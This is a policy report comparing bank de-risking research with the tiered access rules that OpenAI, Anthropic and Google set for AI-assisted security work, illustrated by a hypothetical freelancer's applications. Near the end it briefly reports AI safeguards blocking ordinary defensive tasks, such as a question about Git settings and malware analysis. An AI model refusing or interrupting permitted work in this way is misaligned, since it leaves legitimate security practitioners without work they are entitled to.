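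The Center for Global Development (2015), an American research group that had recently published its own study of de-risking, welcomed the surveys as crucial evidence that the problem was real but said they could not fully establish its scope. Official counts of closures help establish it, though few exist. Inquirer Business' *WB* reported that the Philippine central bank had counted 84 accounts, held by 32 Philippine remittance firms, that 33 foreign banks in 13 countries had closed. Such a count does not depend on who answers a questionnaire, but it leaves out firms that applied for an account and never got one.

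### Charities and the problems nobody recorded

American officials knew even less about charities. In another inquiry, GAO examined 18 US-funded aid projects in Syria, Somalia, Haiti and Kenya. It also searched about 1,300 reports that aid groups had filed with the US Agency for International Development for 2016 and 2017. None explicitly discussed trouble with banks, and the few that touched on it gave too little detail to establish what had gone wrong. According to the Charity & Security Network's summary of the inquiry, the agency generally asked for such information only if a problem affected a project. Read alone, the reports would give the impression that charities had almost no trouble with their banks.

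The network had already published a survey of charities. In 2017, two-thirds of a random sample of 305 American nonprofits that worked abroad said they had trouble getting financial services. The most common complaint was slow wire transfers, reported by 37%. Banks had refused to open accounts for 10% and closed accounts for 6%. Campaigners quote the two-thirds figure, which mostly reflects delays, higher fees and requests for extra documents. A bank managing a charity's risk properly would do some of these things. Refusals and closures are stricter evidence of exclusion, and though less common, they are serious losses for organisations delivering food or medicine.

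The charity figures include refusals, which most other inquiries miss, but they have no comparison group. Nonprofits that work only inside the United States also have transfers delayed and applications refused. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can tell how much of these problems comes from working abroad.

### What regulators found in banks' records

Regulators can get records that researchers cannot. In 2023, a public dispute between the British politician Nigel Farage and the private bank Coutts over the closure of his account led the government to ask whether banks were dropping customers for their opinions. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks' conduct, collected data from 34 banks and payment firms for the year to June 2023. The firms reported no closures made primarily because of a customer's political views. The most common reasons they gave were inactive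 accounts and suspected financial crime. The authority said it needed to do more work to check the data. The firms had classified their own decisions, and a bank that closed an account over a customer's opinions would have little incentive to record that as the main reason.

Early in 2024, Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures from eight large banks showing that they had closed more than 140,000 business accounts, about 2.7% of those they held. This rate is not directly comparable with GAO's much lower American rate of about 1 in 800, because the British total includes businesses that had stopped trading, while GAO counted only closures related to money laundering.

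In August 2025, a US executive order on fair banking directed regulators to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings that the nine largest banks it oversees had restricted services to certain lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, or had required senior staff to approve customers from them. The industries included oil and gas exploration, coal mining, firearms, private prisons, tobacco, adult entertainment and digital assets.

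These findings rest largely on the banks' own policies, which are better evidence of intent than answers to a questionnaire years later. The policies also show that rules applied to whole classes of customers, which even Treasury's narrow definition of de-risking covers. But the OCC did not report how many customers had lost or failed to get an account because of the policies. A bank that required senior approval for coal companies might have approved every one that applied. The OCC was also carrying out an order based on the premise that banks had treated lawful customers unfairly.

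The kinds of customer on the OCC's list also have little in common with those in the earlier surveys. A bank can identify an oil company cheaply and could lose a lot of money by offending it, so the cost of checks cannot explain why a bank would turn one away. Banks had adopted many of these restrictions as environmental or social commitments. The findings are evidence of debanking, and of de-risking in the wide sense that includes avoiding reputational risk, but they provide little evidence about whether banks drop small customers who cost too much to vet.

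### The dispute over cause

Treasury's De-risking Strategy of April 2023 concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop or restrict customers. It found that the customers most often affected were small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in high-risk places, and foreign banks that brought little correspondent business. Critics replied that these customers are unprofitable because of the cost of compliance and banks' fear of their examiners. Treasury also listed compliance costs among the factors that affect profitability, so the two sides partly agree.

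Both sides accept that, in the keep-or-drop calculation, a bank drops a customer when the margin *m* is smaller than *c* + *p* × *L*. Treasury attributes the decision to the comparison as a whole. Critics reply that government rules and penalties strongly influence *c* and *L*, and that examiners affect *p*. The policy question is how much officials could change the outcome by changing the rules or how they enforce them. Lighter rules will not help much if *m* is tiny, but they could help a great deal if *m* is respectable and *c* or *L* is inflated.

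The critics' best evidence comes from banks. Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official, said in a 2015 speech that banks described closing accounts more because taking on the risks had become too expensive than because they could not manage them. Banks were also unsure what supervisors expected and what would happen if they made a mistake. In GAO's survey, nearly two-thirds of border banks that restricted customers said compliance costs had made those customers unprofitable. One bank told GAO it had stopped serving money services businesses so that its regulator would view it favorably. Another stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business, because penalties for failures there might be high enough to shut the whole bank. Several said recent enforcement actions had made them more conservative about the types of business they accepted, and one said many banks in the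 region had stopped serving cross-border businesses because of the 2012 action against HSBC.

The bank that avoided the border town expected a healthy *m* but refused because of *L*, so low revenue does not easily explain its decision. Some transmitters paid their banks monthly compliance charges of between $100 and several thousand dollars, and two told GAO they had to accept whatever their bank charged because new accounts were so hard to find. If *c* were the only obstacle, more banks should have competed for customers who were willing to cover it.

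Danger could also explain that reluctance. Treasury officials told GAO that some Somali transmitters had moved money in the past to help the terrorist group al-Shabaab. A bank that refused them might have judged *p* correctly, and no plausible fee would have changed its decision. But 78% of the remittance firms in the World Bank's survey reported no sanctions or other enforcement action over money laundering or terrorist financing, and neither banks nor firms ranked such violations among the top five reasons for closures. A clean record is only modest evidence of safety, though, because a firm that nobody had inspected would also have one.

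The regulators rejected GAO's account of their role. The Federal Reserve replied that GAO had not found a causal link between the Fed's oversight and banks' decisions. The OCC called GAO's definition of de-risking flawed because it covered decisions about individual customers as well as whole classes of them, and listed other reasons for ending relationships, such as a change of strategy or dormant accounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, objected that GAO had not separated closures prompted by suspected crime from those caused by burdensome rules. GAO conceded that its survey, interviews and statistical model of branch closures could not prove causation, but maintained that together they showed concern about regulators had played a part.

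In January 2015, the FDIC began requiring its examiners to document every case in which they recommended or required that a bank close an account. *Bank Secrecy Act* (Clements 2018), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that they had documented none by December 2017. However, some money transmitters told GAO that their banks had blamed pressure from regulators for account closures.

The FDIC's record and the banks' explanation can both be true. An examiner who asks pointed questions about a bank's transmitter accounts has not recommended closing them, but the bank may close them to avoid answering the questions again next year. The record also covers only the FDIC, relies on examiners to report their own conduct, and starts after many of the closures that transmitters complained about. But banks have reasons to blame regulators. It is easier to tell a customer that the government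 insisted than that the account earns too little, and banks that want lighter rules benefit when Congress hears that the rules hurt migrants and charities.

In the World Bank's survey, remittance firms' answers about the main causes of lost accounts do not independently confirm the banks' answers, because the firms were largely passing on what their banks had told them. The report describes the two sets of answers as mutually reinforcing. Both named profitability, pressure from other banks, fear of regulators, and reputation.

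In that survey, 11 of the 13 governments thought banks could rely on official supervision of remittance firms when deciding whether to serve them, but only 12 of the 25 banks agreed. Five of the banks had stopped serving remittance firms altogether, and said they would return if governments supervised the firms better and regulators spelled out how banks should manage the risk. Five banks are too few to generalise from, and their answer did not commit them to anything, but it points to a part of *c* that officials could lower without excusing anyone from checks. A bank that does not trust a firm's licence has to repeat the supervisor's work at its own expense, for a customer that may bring in only a few hundred dollars a month.

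## Statistical studies of bank withdrawal and its effects

Banks and regulators both have an interest in how they explain bank withdrawal. Records of branches, payments and exports avoid that problem but seldom include the reason for a withdrawal. Researchers therefore have to infer the cause by comparing affected places or firms with similar unaffected ones, so each result is only as reliable as the comparison.

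### Branches and small banks in American counties

Alongside its survey, GAO built a statistical model of branch closures in every American county with a bank branch from 2013 to 2016. GAO used it to estimate how much each county characteristic changed the chance of losing a branch in the next year, holding the others constant.

| Counties compared | Difference in the yearly chance of losing a branch |
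|---|---|
| Most urban and most rural | 22 points higher in urban |
| Official drug-trafficking area and other counties | 11 points higher in trafficking area |
| 70% and 50% of residents under 45 | 9 points higher in younger |
| 200 and no suspicious activity reports per $1 billion of deposits | 8 points higher with reports |
| Income per head of $50,000 and $20,000 | 7 points higher in richer |

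Young, urban and well-paid people are the most likely to bank by phone, which may explain why branches close where they live. Nationally, these factors mattered at least as much as money-laundering risk. Laundering risk mattered more near the Mexican border, where counties were about as urban as the rest of the country and somewhat poorer, but banks filed far more suspicious-activity reports. In the border counties that lost branches, banks had filed about 600 reports per $1 billion of deposits, compared with about 60 in those that lost none. The border town of Calexico, California, lost five of its six branches in three years.

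The number of reports is an ambiguous measure because it rises both when compliance takes more work and when there is more crime. The model also relies on lasting differences between counties, so some unmeasured feature of high-risk counties could be the cause. When GAO looked only at changes within each county over time, none of the results in the table remained statistically significant. However, a county's risk barely changes in four years, so even a real effect would be hard to detect this way. Of ten border banks that discussed their branch closures with GAO, six said compliance played no part.

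*Anti-money laundering enforcement, banks, and the real economy* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2020) offers a better comparison by studying a tightening of American enforcement that cost small banks disproportionately. Small banks left the counties most prone to money laundering, and large banks did more business there. The later version, *The Weight of Compliance*, found that total credit in those counties did not fall relative to other counties, although lending shifted towards standardised, secured and government-supported loans. Small establishments grew, and property prices rose, as did wages and employment in businesses that sell locally.

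This is the strongest evidence against assuming that bank withdrawal harms the places it affects. The finding depends on high-risk counties otherwise keeping pace with the rest, so a stronger property boom in those counties would distort it. County totals could also hide individual losses. A shopkeeper whose small bank lent on personal knowledge might not qualify for a large bank's standard loan, even if the county as a whole borrowed as much as before.

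Slutzky's *Drug Money and Bank Lending* found that anti-laundering policy in Colombia hurt the wider economy. The policy reduced bank deposits in drug-trafficking areas, and the banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending elsewhere. Small firms that borrowed from these banks had lower sales, investment and profits, and employed fewer people. The result may differ from the American one because the Colombian banks lost money they would have lent, whereas large American banks were ready to replace small ones. However, the harm in Colombia came from lost deposits, not from banks refusing risky customers, so it is evidence about the harm of enforcement more than about de-risking.

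### The retreat of correspondent banks

The longest record of withdrawal comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) uses data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send most of their international payment messages, to count the banks that exchanged these messages between each pair of countries. The total fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, and the number of direct links between countries fell from 10,800 to 9,800, while the value of payments grew.

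The number of correspondent banking relationships continued to fall. BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* put the total loss at about 25% by 2020, a year in which the value of payments rose by 7%. A BIS speech in November 2025 extended the data to 2022 and still described a global retreat.

Few countries lost access entirely. Rice and von Peter examined nearly 46,000 possible routes between countries and found that banks could send money directly on at least 14% of them and through one other country on another 74%. Eight destinations could not receive money through the network, and four Pacific islands could not send it.

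Remittance prices fell in most countries that lost correspondent banks. But every country where prices rose had lost correspondents, and prices tended to fall less where more correspondents had left. The withdrawals may have slowed a general decline in prices, although poverty and instability could also explain why some countries had both fewer correspondents and expensive transfers.

### What exporters lost

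In June 2014, American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside $1.1 billion, and the previous record fine, HSBC's, was less than a quarter as large. The fine sharply raised *L* in the keep-or-drop calculation, although banks had learned nothing new about most of their customers. The share of business held by the largest correspondent banks was stable until 2014 and then rose steadily.

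Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied how local banks' loss of correspondent banks affected exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They asked local banks when they had lost correspondents and located the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns where at least one branch's bank had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where no branch's bank had yet lost one. The final comparison covered 23,751 firms between 2011 and 2020.

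In the year of the loss, exporters in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than other exporters. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Their export revenue was 53% lower after two years, counting firms that had stopped exporting. They sold more at home in later years, but not enough to make up the difference, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer people. The firms had not caused the loss, and most evidently could not solve the problem by switching banks. The version of *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues) accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies* also reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

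The four-year figure is surprisingly large for firms that might not have banked with the affected branch. Some of the data also depends on bank executives remembering how many correspondents they had years earlier. One of the two estimation methods found small differences between the groups before any correspondent left, so their trends may already have differed slightly. In support of the result, Borchert and colleagues repeated the analysis for firms whose main bank they knew, where a real effect should be stronger, and found a larger immediate effect of 5.1 points.

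### Countries on a warning list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries whose controls it considers weak. Its grey list doesn't prohibit business with a country, but it signals to banks that regulators may look harder at payments there. One British bank estimated that the extra checks, known as enhanced due diligence, added £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of maintaining a correspondent account, which was otherwise no more than £2,400.

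*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used monthly SWIFT payment counts from 2004 to 2014 to study countries added to an international list of places at high risk of money laundering. It compared each country's payments before and after listing, adjusting for worldwide changes and the country's own trend. Listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. The fall could take a year or more to appear. The paper found no robust effect on exports, remittances or aid.

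Payments to some listed countries were unusually high before they were listed, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, found no effect on a different measure, cross-border bank liabilities. They repeated earlier analyses that had found that listing reduced these liabilities, and the effect disappeared when they added more complete data.

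The newest study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), again finds an effect. It combined banking, investment and currency data for 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. It estimated the change around each listing and tested for a sudden break at publication, when many banks update their automated risk ratings. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, while outflows changed less. Countries that left the list recovered only 40–70% of the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks are slower to return than to leave because rebuilding a correspondent relationship has a fixed cost.

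Their quarterly data have few observations close to any one listing, and banks often expect the listing. Still, two studies with different data and methods both found that incoming money fell more than outgoing money. The Case-Ruchala and Nance result is a reason to distrust exact figures, because the choice of data can produce or remove an effect.

### Crime, cash and informal channels

The harm from bank withdrawal might be justified if it kept criminals out of the banks. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, uses the fact that the FATF evaluates countries at different times to estimate the effects of evaluation. Evaluations increased the number of laundering cases that authorities detected by 37%, but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Detection may have risen because investigators were looking harder, and data on trafficking are so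 poor that a modest fall could go unnoticed.

Trade between countries fell by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers can use to disguise payments, for example by overstating an invoice. Some of the lost trade may therefore have been fake. Foreign direct investment rose by 8%, which suggests that stricter standards can also reassure investors.

The University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* reports that a review co-led by criminologist Peter Reuter found no evidence that laundering had declined since the international anti-laundering system began in 1989. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so the review could not rule out that laundering would have grown faster without the checks.

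The evidence that lawful customers moved to cash is stronger for particular firms, such as the money transmitters that GAO interviewed, than for whole economies. Rice and von Peter point out that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite losing correspondent banks, and that the United States ships more $100 bills to countries with a reputation for corruption. Neither fact establishes that lawful customers moved to cash, because remittances could have kept arriving through banks in a third country, and people in corrupt countries may have wanted dollars long before any correspondent bank left.

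Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, did find that recorded remittances between Australia and Somalia, and between Australia and five Asian countries, fell in 2014 and 2015. Collin and colleagues cite this finding and report that AUSTRAC blamed de-risking. The figures can't show whether families received less money or the money traveled unrecorded. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge the same gap in their currency data, which omit informal transfers and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), so the true loss to listed countries may be smaller than the measured one.

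Only the Colombian research tested directly whether activity had moved into the informal economy. An earlier version by Slutzky used satellite images of lights at night, which pick up economic activity whether or not anyone reports it. The images showed no sign of such a shift, so the losses appear to have been real. But the images can't show how businesses are paid, and the result provides little evidence about remittances.

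### The riskiest customers or the least profitable

A country's risk strongly predicted withdrawal. Rice and von Peter found that countries the FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others between 2012 and 2018. Corruption also predicted losses. So did slow growth and weak trade, which is consistent with banks leaving markets that earned them little. Market size hardly mattered, which counts against the idea that banks simply dropped the smallest markets. Years under American sanctions did not predict losses, and some sanctioned countries gained correspondents.

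A high-risk designation raises a bank's costs even if the country is no more dangerous than before, so these results cannot show whether banks were responding to danger or to cost. The grey-list research comes closer to separating the two. During the period that Collin and colleagues studied, the FATF mostly judged whether a country had passed the right laws, not whether those laws stopped criminals. Afghanistan avoided a worse listing by passing legislation a day before a meeting. Payments fell by a similar amount at the two milder levels of listing, although only the second level called for enhanced due diligence. Banks seem to have reacted more to the prospect of scrutiny than to new information about crime.

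Prices show signs of the same thing. In *Clean Money, High Costs?*, Stebunovs (2025) found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of international payments more in rich countries with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement, even though the risk is lower in rich countries. Stebunovs attributes part of this to enforcement that makes banks charge each customer for its own risk, when they might otherwise cover the cost with income from safer customers. A small customer in a risky category then has to cover that cost itself or leave the bank.

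Banks that lost correspondents gave both explanations. Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 banks in 28 economies, and 37% said the main reason was too little business to justify the cost of extra checks. Another 32% cited stricter enforcement, and 3% cited lower demand. The first two reasons overlap, as they did in the dispute over Treasury's findings.

Banks most likely chose which categories to avoid based on their official or assumed risk, then kept the customers within them that could pay for the checks. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare how often the customers that banks dropped and those they kept were laundering money, but payment and trade records do not contain that information.

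### What to expect when checks cost more elsewhere

If checking costs or penalties rose sharply in another industry, such as AI access for security work, total use would be a poor guide to who had lost access. International payments grew while a quarter of correspondent relationships disappeared. An AI company could likewise report record use by security professionals while serving fewer small firms and freelancers. Counts of customers by size and type would show this, as would counts of refused applicants.

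Early figures would probably understate the effect, since in the banking studies exporters' losses grew for four years and payments to listed countries took a year or more to respond. Access might also be slow to return after a temporary scare, because a company that had dismantled its process for reviewing freelancers would have to rebuild it before admitting them again.

Some of the losses would fall on people who never applied for access. A Croatian exporter lost sales because a foreign bank stopped serving the exporter's bank. Similarly, a hospital could lose its security tester because an AI company refused the tester access, and the hospital would not appear in any record of refusals.

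The overall harm would depend on whether other providers replaced those that withdrew. In the American counties that small banks left, large banks took their place and local business did well, but exporters in south-eastern Europe found no adequate replacement.

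## What the AI companies' published access rules require

A refused customer loses less if another provider will take them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules about who may apply to use AI for advanced security work, which partly shows whether a refused customer has an alternative. These rules change every few weeks, so any statement about them needs a date.

OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate scheme. In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. On 10 August it introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

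Anthropic began in April too, with two programmes. Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations its strongest model, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened restrictions on less capable models for other security professionals, with a single level of access. On 6 October, Anthropic split the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing members to the highest, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

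Anthropic has changed its target time for reviewing an application twice. The target was two business days under the single-level scheme described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, and seven business days in the October rules. The current rules, which Anthropic revised after releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, set a target of two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the next.

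Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, opened on 2 September. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, announced it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

### The tiers in late 2026

The table compares the two companies' tiers with the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Phishing-resistant login means signing in with something a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key.

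| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Security demands | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on older general models, up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Adults on a paid plan; organisations; governments | Hardware security key for individuals | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval | Organisations | For GPT-6 Cyber, a list of approved internet addresses | None |
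| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Two-step login; access keys replaced weekly | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices; at most 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
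| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations authorised to test such systems | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection; at most 25 users | None |
| Google Fairwind | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team | Phishing-resistant login; records of employees' use | None |

Identity documents, data retention and recourse vary by company more than by tier.

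| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Government ID and other checks, through Persona | Physical government photo ID and possibly a selfie, through Persona; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number | Background check on the organisation |
| Data retention | Separate from Daybreak approval, which does not bring zero retention | Required by default, with exemptions for some organisations | No published rule |
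| After a refusal | Another attempt, if the system offers one | Help form for failed identity checks; new application after seven days | No published appeal |

According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue does not loosen restrictions on its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, which keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has approval for Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so they can get looser restrictions only on older models. OpenAI is working to extend Blue to GPT-6 Astra. At Anthropic, even the lowest tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest cyber model, but that tier limits the kind of work users can do.

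Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a 30-day default for keeping users' prompts and the model's answers. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data on infrastructure they control. OpenAI does not change customers' existing retention settings, although it warned in April that its more permissive models might have limits on uses it could not see.

### One freelancer's applications

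Suppose a freelance researcher, Ines, spends half her week looking for vulnerabilities in the systems of companies that pay rewards, known as bug bounties, for finding them. She spends the other half testing small businesses' systems under contract.

At Anthropic, Ines needs a paid plan, though the application itself is free. She has to verify as either a business or an individual, and Anthropic warns that the choice affects the application. For proof of identity, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences, and state, provincial or national identity cards. Anthropic accepts physical documents from most countries if they are undamaged and in date. It does not accept temporary paper IDs, so if Ines has only a paper substitute while her passport is being renewed, she has to wait.

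She also describes her security work and attests that she uses two-step login and replaces her API keys (the credentials that let programs call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting API keys for this tier. If Anthropic approves her, access turns on automatically, but on the cheapest paid plan she must buy extra usage credits to run Mythos.

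Approval covers her bug bounty work, because Anthropic treats independent bounty research as internal use. Her contract work counts as external use and needs a second approval, which takes about a week and requires the name and title of a company officer who signs off. The second approval might not help much, because Anthropic puts penetration testing in Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for.

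OpenAI requires more before it checks Ines's identity. She must buy a paid plan, turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and register a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. A passkey stored on her phone or in a password manager does not qualify, and neither do two key models made by TrustKey. She therefore pays for the key before she knows whether OpenAI will accept her.

Advanced Account Security also disables account recovery by email and text message, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). If Ines loses every sign-in method and her recovery keys, she may lose her account permanently. Organisations have an easier alternative. They can attest that their staff already use phishing-resistant login. For individuals, OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 June for members using its most permissive models, then 1 September for all individual accounts,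 and finally gave existing members until 1 October.

The identity check combines a government ID, other KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, Biometric Update reported in July. OpenAI publishes no target time for the whole review. If OpenAI approves Ines, she may test a client's systems with the client's explicit authorisation. She may not give the client access or build Daybreak into anything customers use. OpenAI's rules on contract work are therefore looser than Anthropic's, even though Blue covers only OpenAI's older models.

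She cannot apply to Google as an individual because its partners must be organisations. Partners may give access only to internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams. Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. It promises to respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", but makes no such promise to ineligible applicants.

If Ines fails Anthropic's identity check, she can retake the photograph or use another document, and then ask for help through a form. When Anthropic reviews an appeal, it can look at the records Persona holds. If she passes the identity check but Anthropic rejects the application, she can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic advises linking to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

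An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check can try again only if the system offers another attempt. Support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. When individual Blue users lost access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification, the company apologised but told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

### Individual assessment or category exclusion

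Some of these rules require a reviewer to consider each applicant, while others exclude everyone with a certain characteristic, whatever evidence they could offer. This matters because Treasury's narrow definition of de-risking covers only decisions about broad categories of customers.

| Rule | Company | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals cannot apply for higher tiers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Category exclusion |
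| Individuals cannot apply at all | Google | Category exclusion |
| Programme unavailable in some regions | OpenAI | Category exclusion |
| Applicants under 18 not eligible | OpenAI | Category exclusion |
| No approval for products whose users can prompt the model | Anthropic | Category exclusion |
| Evidence of skill and past work for Red Team Access | Anthropic | Individual assessment |
| Trust, risk, intended use and value to security generally | OpenAI | Individual assessment |
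| Security history and ethical record | Google | Individual assessment |
| Legal environment, risk of diversion, mainly military, intelligence or police customers | Anthropic, October 2026 | Either, depending on how reviewers apply it |
| Paid plan, hardware key, login requirements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Neither: most applicants can meet them at a cost |

Some category exclusions, such as an age limit, are easy to defend because they are simple to apply and exclude few working professionals. The bar on individuals matters more, and it has grown stricter at OpenAI. In April OpenAI offered its most permissive model to "vetted security vendors, organizations, and researchers". Its August announcement described both Blue and Red as "available for approved individuals and organizations". The help page now reserves Red for organisations, so individuals whom OpenAI would previously have assessed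 are excluded by default, though some may get access as an exception.

GAO's survey of American banks could not distinguish banks that limited money transmitters from banks that refused them. The AI companies' published rules make that distinction clear. Google refuses individuals, while OpenAI and Anthropic limit them to a lower tier, which is closer to a bank offering a basic account than to a bank closing one. Under Congress's wider definition, restricting a category of customers can also be de-risking, but only if the company does so to avoid the risk instead of managing it.

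Anthropic's evidence requirements help to show which it is doing, because they determine whether a freelancer can get in by setting up a one-person company. Usually that isn't enough. A small testing firm with no accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with qualifications in offensive security, publish information about its services, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A second tester provides some supervision, so the two-tester rule looks like an attempt to manage danger.

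But a testing firm can skip that list if it holds one of several credentials in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability listed in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. Ines cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual, even if she has published a flaw under her own name. But if she owns a one-person company and publishes the flaw under its name, the company appears to meet the evidence requirement. The company must still attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, but with no other staff she would in effect be vouching for herself. Anthropic says meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers may turn such firms away. If they don't, the rule excludes Ines as an individual only because she lacks a company registration.

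Other rules are harder to explain by the cost of checking customers. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25, and if a customer exceeds the cap in its developer console, every workspace there loses access until the number falls. The caps make more sense as a way to limit how many people could misuse or leak the strongest abilities, since a company that cared only about spreading the cost of one review would want as many users per customer as possible. OpenAI also warns customers that buying a contract does not by itself guarantee access to Daybreak. Still, a customer that spends a lot could get a faster or friendlier review even if no published rule provides for it.

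Geography is the clearest case in which an applicant's own conduct may not matter. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, but its help page doesn't list the regions, so researchers may learn they are excluded only when they try to apply. In July 2026, *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also restricting access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. The published rules do not explain what makes a jurisdiction higher-risk.

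Anthropic was more open about its reasons in its October edition. Organisations might be ineligible if their main business was not defence or if Anthropic could not confirm who they were. Anthropic would also consider the legal and regulatory environment, and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the organisation to hand over access. It promised a "more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

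A security firm cannot change its country's laws, so applying the legal test uniformly would shut out careful and careless firms alike. The wording allows this, but it also allows a reviewer to ask instead whether a particular firm keeps its access somewhere its government can't reach. The rule about customers doesn't automatically exclude governments, since the current edition lists the evidence that a government red team should supply.

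The current edition no longer includes the list of grounds. Anthropic may have stopped using them, or it may have shortened the page and kept applying them. A refused firm could have guessed at the reason in October, but now it has less information. Anthropic also reviews each applicant for Specialized Access jointly with the US government.

### What remains open without approval

Most everyday defensive work doesn't require approval. Anthropic lists code review, patching known issues and sorting security alerts as work its general models will do for anyone, and its October edition added finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. OpenAI's standard access covers secure code review, patching and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might approach a system). A small company can do much of the work of checking its own software without submitting identity documents.

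In practice, the safeguards can block even this kind of ordinary work, as when Anthropic's tool blocked the practitioner's question about Git settings. Anthropic also warned in October that its filters might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, both common defensive tasks, for people without approval. Both companies tell approved users to expect some refusals too.

Companies can also give people a restricted model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not ask the model for an exploit. It also announced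 $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Google lets any Cloud customer use CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, with publicly available models.

This is a better response to risk than closing a bank account, because the excluded customer still receives part of the service. It helps people who want their own code repaired, but does less for Ines, whose clients pay her to prove that an attacker could get in.

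OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to give defenders broad access. In April OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to rely less on manual decisions by automating approvals based on objective evidence. On the same day Willison (2026) pointed out that researchers who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in an extra application form. The self-service check applied only to the lower level of access.

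Under its single-level scheme, Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and provided an appeal form for them. Under its current rules, it suggests that they submit a new application instead. That may work just as well if the applicant knows what went wrong, but an appeal is a request to review a decision that may have been mistaken.

### What the rules cannot show

The rules do not include the number of applicants the companies refuse. OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals, Google counted more than 650 Fairwind partners in September, and Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. None of these announcements gives the number of applications, so the number of refusals cannot be worked out from them either.

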